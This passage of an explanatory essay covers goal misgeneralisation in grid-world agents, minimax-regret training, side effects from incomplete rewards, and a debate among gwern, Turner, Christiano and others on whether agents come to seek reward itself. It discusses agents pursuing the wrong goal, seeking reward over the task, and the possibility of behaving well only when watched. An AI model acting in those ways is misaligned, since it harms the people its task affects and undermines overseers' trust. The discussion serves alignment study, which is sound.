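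The network may also represent the goal's location incorrectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a way to check this for language models moving through a grid. A probe reconstructs the model's internal map, and the researchers test whether an action that is wrong for the real grid would be right for the reconstructed one. If so, the model may be pursuing the right goal with a faulty map. The apparent fault may also come from the probe, whose overall accuracy in one comparison was 75 per cent before the model reasoned about its move and 60 per cent afterwards.

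### How often must training separate the features?

Moving the goal away from its usual location in even a few training levels can change what an agent pursues. In the CoinRun experiments by Langosco and colleagues, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also learned to reach coins elsewhere. In the first maze, however, agents kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region.

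Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a small number of separating levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once an agent's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this agent. Their first theorem proves that this kind of failure can occur, but not that it will, whenever the share of separating levels is no greater than the error allowed in training.

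Their alternative is to choose training levels by the agent's *regret*, which is

regret in a level = best possible return − the agent's return

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A second program, the adversary, looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. The agent's objective, called *minimax regret*, is to minimize its regret on the worst mixture of levels the adversary could choose.

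If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. By the second theorem, an agent within ε of the minimax objective loses at most ε on average in any mixture of levels. A policy that ignores the cheese can't meet this condition when ε is small, however rare the separating levels are in the original training set.

The experiments used three small grid worlds and varied the share of levels that separated the rewarded goal from its usual cue, from 0.001 to 10 per cent. With ordinary training, agents misgeneralised until this share reached about 10 per cent in a maze with cheese in the corner and in a version of keys and chests. When the usual cue was a dish under the cheese instead of a corner, they stopped misgeneralising at 1 per cent.

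All the regret-based methods worked in the corner maze when 1 per cent of levels were separating, and some worked with fewer. The most successful adversary could edit existing levels and had access to the best possible return in each one. Agents trained with it pursued the intended goal in all three environments, at every nonzero share of separating levels the researchers tested.

The adversary usually has to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past results. In the keys and chests environment, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance when there are few chests, so the adversary can underestimate the agent's regret and neglect the levels the agent most needs. With this estimate, the method that edits levels did worse than ordinary training.

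Regret-based training can exploit a rare example, but the adversary must first find or create one. When the original levels contained no separating examples, the method could still work if the edits could produce them. The method also needs a reward that remains correct in these unusual levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the agents' returns, not their features. The network of an agent that learned to reach cheese throughout the maze must have encoded the cheese's location in some form, but the network of an agent that kept going to the corner may have encoded it too. Probing agents trained with slightly more and slightly fewer separating levels than they needed would show whether the cheese's location becomes readable from the features before the agent starts to pursue the cheese.

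## Can an agent care about what it does not represent?

Here, saying that an agent "cares" about a vase means only that a change in the vase, with everything else the same, would change what the agent does. An agent cannot respond to a difference that its network erases. If its encoder produces the same features whether the vase is whole or broken, no head attached to that encoder can make the agent treat the two cases differently, even though the agent can still break the vase.

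### The argument in the small room

In the 3 by 3 room with the goal in the top right corner, suppose the vase stands in the top middle square and breaks if the agent steps there. Let s be a state in which the vase is whole, and s′ the same state with the vase broken. With f for the encoder and h for the head, the argument runs:

1. The encoder merges the two states, so f(s) = f(s′).
2. Every head h therefore gives the same output in both, h(f(s)) = h(f(s′)).
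3. The agent therefore chooses each action with the same probability in both.

As long as the encoder stays fixed and supplies all the agent's information, the agent's behaviour cannot depend on the state of the vase. This holds whether the head is a single layer or a deep network, and whatever reward it learns from.

An agent that does not represent a vase can still look careful around it. From the bottom left corner, an agent that moves right to the wall and then up never touches the vase, while one that moves up first and then right breaks it every time. Both reach the goal in four steps and earn the same reward, and neither needs to represent the vase. The first agent could avoid the vase for a thousand episodes and still break it when it starts from the top left corner.

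### Where real networks depart from the argument

Real encoders rarely merge two states exactly. In the two-weight model of the lamp, training could leave the irrelevant signal at 87 per cent of its strength. The head can then give the two states different outputs, but the difference is limited. If their features differ by ε, and the head's output changes by at most K per unit of distance between features, the outputs differ by at most K·ε.

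A new head can have a larger K than the old one. If the encoder has shrunk the vase signal to a hundredth of its original size, a weight of 100 restores it, but the head needs time to learn that weight. If the encoder is frozen and multiplies the signal by u, a linear head trained in small steps corrects its error at a rate proportional to u². A signal at a tenth of its original strength therefore takes a hundred times as long to learn, and in a short transfer test it could look the same as a missing signal.

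Other features can also stand in for the missing one. If the lamp is on exactly when the vase is whole, an agent that represents only the lamp can learn to go around the vase. It would seem to care about the vase until someone changed the lamp. An agent that remembers stepping on the top middle square could also infer that the vase is broken, even if its encoder gives the same features for a screen with a broken vase as for one with a whole vase. For such an agent, step 1 has to cover the memory as well as the screen.

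Further training can also undo the merging, because the screens still differ and the encoder can learn to separate them. In the two-weight model, the update to the encoder's weight u is proportional to the head's weight w. If u is zero and a new head has a nonzero w, an error that depends on the vase will move u away from zero. If both weights are zero, neither changes. To learn this distinction, the agent also needs experience in which the state of the vase affects the reward.

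The argument therefore limits what an agent can respond to now, but not what it could learn to respond to.

### Rewards that leave things out

A *negative side effect* is harm that an agent does while pursuing something else. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives two examples with different causes. A self-driving car that minimises travel time may drive fast through a puddle and splash pedestrians. It could detect both the puddle and the people and still have no reason to slow down. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. A penalty for hurting people would not have helped, because the robot could not tell hair from dust.

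The pedestrians come to harm because the objective leaves them out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse this kind of harm mathematically. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the robot's objective, the *proxy*, includes only J of them (J < L). The attributes compete for limited resources.

One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

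Suppose these two start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, for a total utility of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources evenly towards the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero and the other two reach about 7.07. The proxy increases throughout, so it can't be used to detect when utility begins to fall.

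Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy's value. The minimum might be tolerable, so this result alone does not imply disaster.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be as large as one likes:

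- More of any attribute always increases utility and always uses up resources.
- The robot pushes the proxy as high as it can go.
- For any level of utility, the set of feasible states at or above that level is *compact*. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The compactness condition is also necessary for the guarantee. Without it, a robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

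Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not depend on what the robot represents, because they treat the robot as a black box. A recommendation system can reduce well-being without any feature for well-being if the choices that raise revenue also lower well-being. But the theorem assumes complete optimisation, and a network with narrow features may not find every way to trade well-being for revenue. In that case, narrow features would limit the damage by making the agent less competent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works on reducing the risk by limiting how strongly an agent optimises.

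The vase fits this model only when sparing it lowers the agent's return. An agent that starts in the bottom left corner can avoid the vase without losing any return. From the top left corner, the direct route takes two steps and the detour around the vase takes four. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route gives a return of 0.9 and the detour gives 0.729, so sparing the vase lowers the return by 0.171.

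Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, and both may require the agent's features to capture more than the original proxy did. One is to hold the attributes the proxy omits constant while the robot improves the others. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in utility, but the robot has to avoid changing a large and unknown set of things. To do this itself, the robot needs features that track those things or something reliably correlated with them.

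The other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. If the robot wastes no resources, small improvements in the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they require, increase total utility. The person then has to update the proxy's list of attributes before the robot moves too far. If the robot might waste resources without limit, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee. Each revision also changes the reward, so a robot with narrow features may be slow to learn the new one.

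### What would a later penalty for broken vases need?

Suppose the designers now subtract 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent breaks the vase, and start the agent in the top left corner. Some episodes begin with the vase whole and others with it already broken. If the agent's features include the vase's condition, a new head can learn the best response to each case. When the vase is whole, the agent takes the detour, because that yields 0.729 and the direct route yields only 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. When the vase is already broken, it takes the direct route.

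If the encoder merges the two conditions, a head without memory can learn only the better response on average:

| Episodes that begin with a whole vase | Average value of the direct route | Value of the detour | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.65 | 0.729 | Always takes the detour, even when the vase is already broken |
| One in five | 0.80 | 0.729 | Always goes straight, and breaks every whole vase |

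The penalty is correct in both rows, and changing its size would not let the agent distinguish the two conditions. Only retraining the encoder or giving the agent another source of information would do that. A large enough penalty would save every vase, but the agent would also take needless detours.

The agent can save the vase in the first row because it knows its own position and the vase never moves. If the vase stood in a different square each time, the agent would also need to represent the vase's location. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly point out that when a person or an outside system supplies the penalty, the agent may need to observe only the conditions that trigger the harm, not the harm itself.

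They also distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as undesirable. A robot may see the scratch it made on a wall but not try to avoid making another. This robot needs feedback, whereas one that cannot see scratches may also need new features or sensors.

In one method from Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent learns a penalty from feedback but still puts its original task first. The designers set a *slack*, the most reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. Starting from the top left corner, the agent would walk around the vase only if the slack were at least 0.171. The researchers warn that this method does not suit safety-critical harms, because the task still has priority. Learning from breakages also does more harm when the damage is irreversible.

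### Gwern and Turner on Othello

A later penalty may have nothing to act on, depending on what reward training does to an agent's knowledge. The pseudonymous AI writer gwern and the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued about this in the comments on an online post by Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of neural networks.

The post was about Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without seeing a board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes could read the board from the network's activations. The probes had to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Earlier linear probes, which classified discs as black or white, had done poorly.

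Nanda said that a similar network, trained on games between strong players, seemed to have a much worse model of the board. A reader suggested training a network on legal moves first, freezing it, and then adding new layers that would learn to win. Nanda replied that this might work, but the new layers might not use the board model.

Gwern expected it to fail in the limit, because an agent that maximises reward needs to model only what affects reward. For example, in a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move, the best agent would learn to press the button and nothing else about Othello.

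Turner doubted that we can learn much about real training from such limits. Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same optimal policy, some using a world model and others using simple rules. The setting that training finds depends on the starting network and the learning process.

Gwern narrowed the claim in reply, saying that outside simple problems like Othello, most agents would not converge fully and would keep traces of what they knew before. But a small model distilled from a large one for fast robot control could lose much of the knowledge its task did not require. Gwern also said that forgetting is easy to prevent by changing the objective, for example by adding a loss for reconstructing the world's state. In gwern's view, though, reward alone teaches an agent only as much about the world as it needs, and a complete world model is neither necessary nor sufficient for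 earning reward.

Turner answered that developers don't train large language models to convergence, because that would waste computing power, so the relevant case is training that stops early.

When there is one reward, the theory of state abstraction supports gwern's claim about what an agent needs to represent. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion for an agent that must succeed at many goals with several steps. Neither result supports gwern's stronger suggestion that training eliminates irrelevant knowledge as waste, since the usual losses don't penalise surplus information. In the reader's proposal, the frozen layers would keep the board model even if the new layers didn't use it.

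The two Othello networks are weak evidence about reward, because both learned by predicting moves in recorded games. One network also trained on about 180 times as many games as the other. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports 132,588 championship games and 23,796,010 synthetic ones. The network trained on strong play may have had a worse board model simply because it saw fewer and less varied games.

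### Does an agent come to pursue the reward itself?

Turner's doubts about convergence come from his broader view, set out in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), that training on reward does not generally produce an agent that seeks reward for its own sake. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to press it.

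Turner thinks convergence theorems don't settle the matter, because they require exploration that no sensible agent would attempt. An agent that had to try every action would soon destroy itself. He later specified that the essay addresses algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment.

The replies to Turner disagreed about what training would favour in a more capable agent. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should select for reward-seeking. He thought incomplete exploration would keep the agent pursuing the original task only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice.

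Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, replied that the order of learning matters. If reward and task completion coincide in the first examples, the agent may come to want either or both. Richard Ngo agreed that incomplete exploration could leave an agent with other goals, though he thought Turner had overstated how many people were making the mistake. Lukas Finnveden pointed to rewards based on human ratings, where an agent could almost always get slightly more reward by working out what the rater will like.

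In the later online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern answers with an example of two agents trained by the same algorithm to choose between two levers. The first, a simple network with no input, learns to always pull the left lever, which gives the reward. It does not track reward, so it keeps pulling left if the rewards are swapped after training ends. The second, a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, can track reward. After the swap, it might pull the wrong lever five times and then change to the other, with no change to its weights.

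The merging argument explains why the simple network can't adapt. It has no input, so it can't distinguish between any situations, including those before and after the swap. Access to past rewards makes tracking possible but does not guarantee it. In the same discussion, Seth Herd, who has researched dopamine and decision-making, argued that agents that predict the results of their actions and choose the highest expected reward would pursue reward. These arguments concern different kinds of agent, so Turner could be right about a simple PPO policy and Herd about an agent that plans.

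### Do narrow features make an agent safer?

The merging argument gives one reason to think an agent cannot care about what it does not represent. An agent with no information about its reward button cannot set out to press it, and an agent whose features are the same whether or not anyone is watching cannot behave well only when watched. Narrow features would therefore limit what an agent can want, at least while its encoder is fixed and no other feature reveals the missing information.

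To rely on this protection, engineers would have to show that the agent does not represent the fact. A failed linear probe is not enough, because the agent may represent the fact in a form the probe can't read. The protection also covers only harms that require the agent to notice something, which excludes the vase and the sleeping woman's hair.

The opposite reading is that narrow features leave an agent with crude proxies and without the concepts it would need to learn a better goal. Turner suggests that a network is easier to update along the lines of concepts it already has. For example, someone who already runs from wolves, and is then frightened by a bear, can learn to run from large furry animals in general. An agent without a feature for vases has no such concept to extend when the penalty is introduced. Gwern similarly warned that designers who hope to add safety criteria by drawing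 on a model's internal knowledge may find that a smaller, distilled model no longer has that knowledge.

Richer features would not be enough either. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied encoded the cheese's location but still often went to the corner instead. Having the feature makes a correction easier to learn, but training still has to connect the feature to behaviour.

The second reading has more evidence for agents like those in Atari games and mazes. In the maze experiments by Wang and colleagues, encoders trained for one goal worked poorly for distant goals, and agents in several experiments pursued the wrong cue. No comparable experiment has shown that narrow features prevented an agent from doing deliberate harm. Nor has anyone directly measured how much longer a narrow agent takes than a broad one to learn a new penalty.

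An agent built on a pretrained language model probably already has features for vases, buttons and the idea of reward itself, because the model learned from a vast amount of text before its first reward. Turner left pretraining out of his 2022 analysis, and later accepted that it makes reward-seeking more plausible, since training can strengthen a concept that is already there. Reward training might remove this knowledge or merely leave it unused. Gwern expected a large model to keep most of it. The 2026 comparison of the robot model π0.5 before and after reinforcement learning is consistent with that, but it did not test for knowledge the reward never used.
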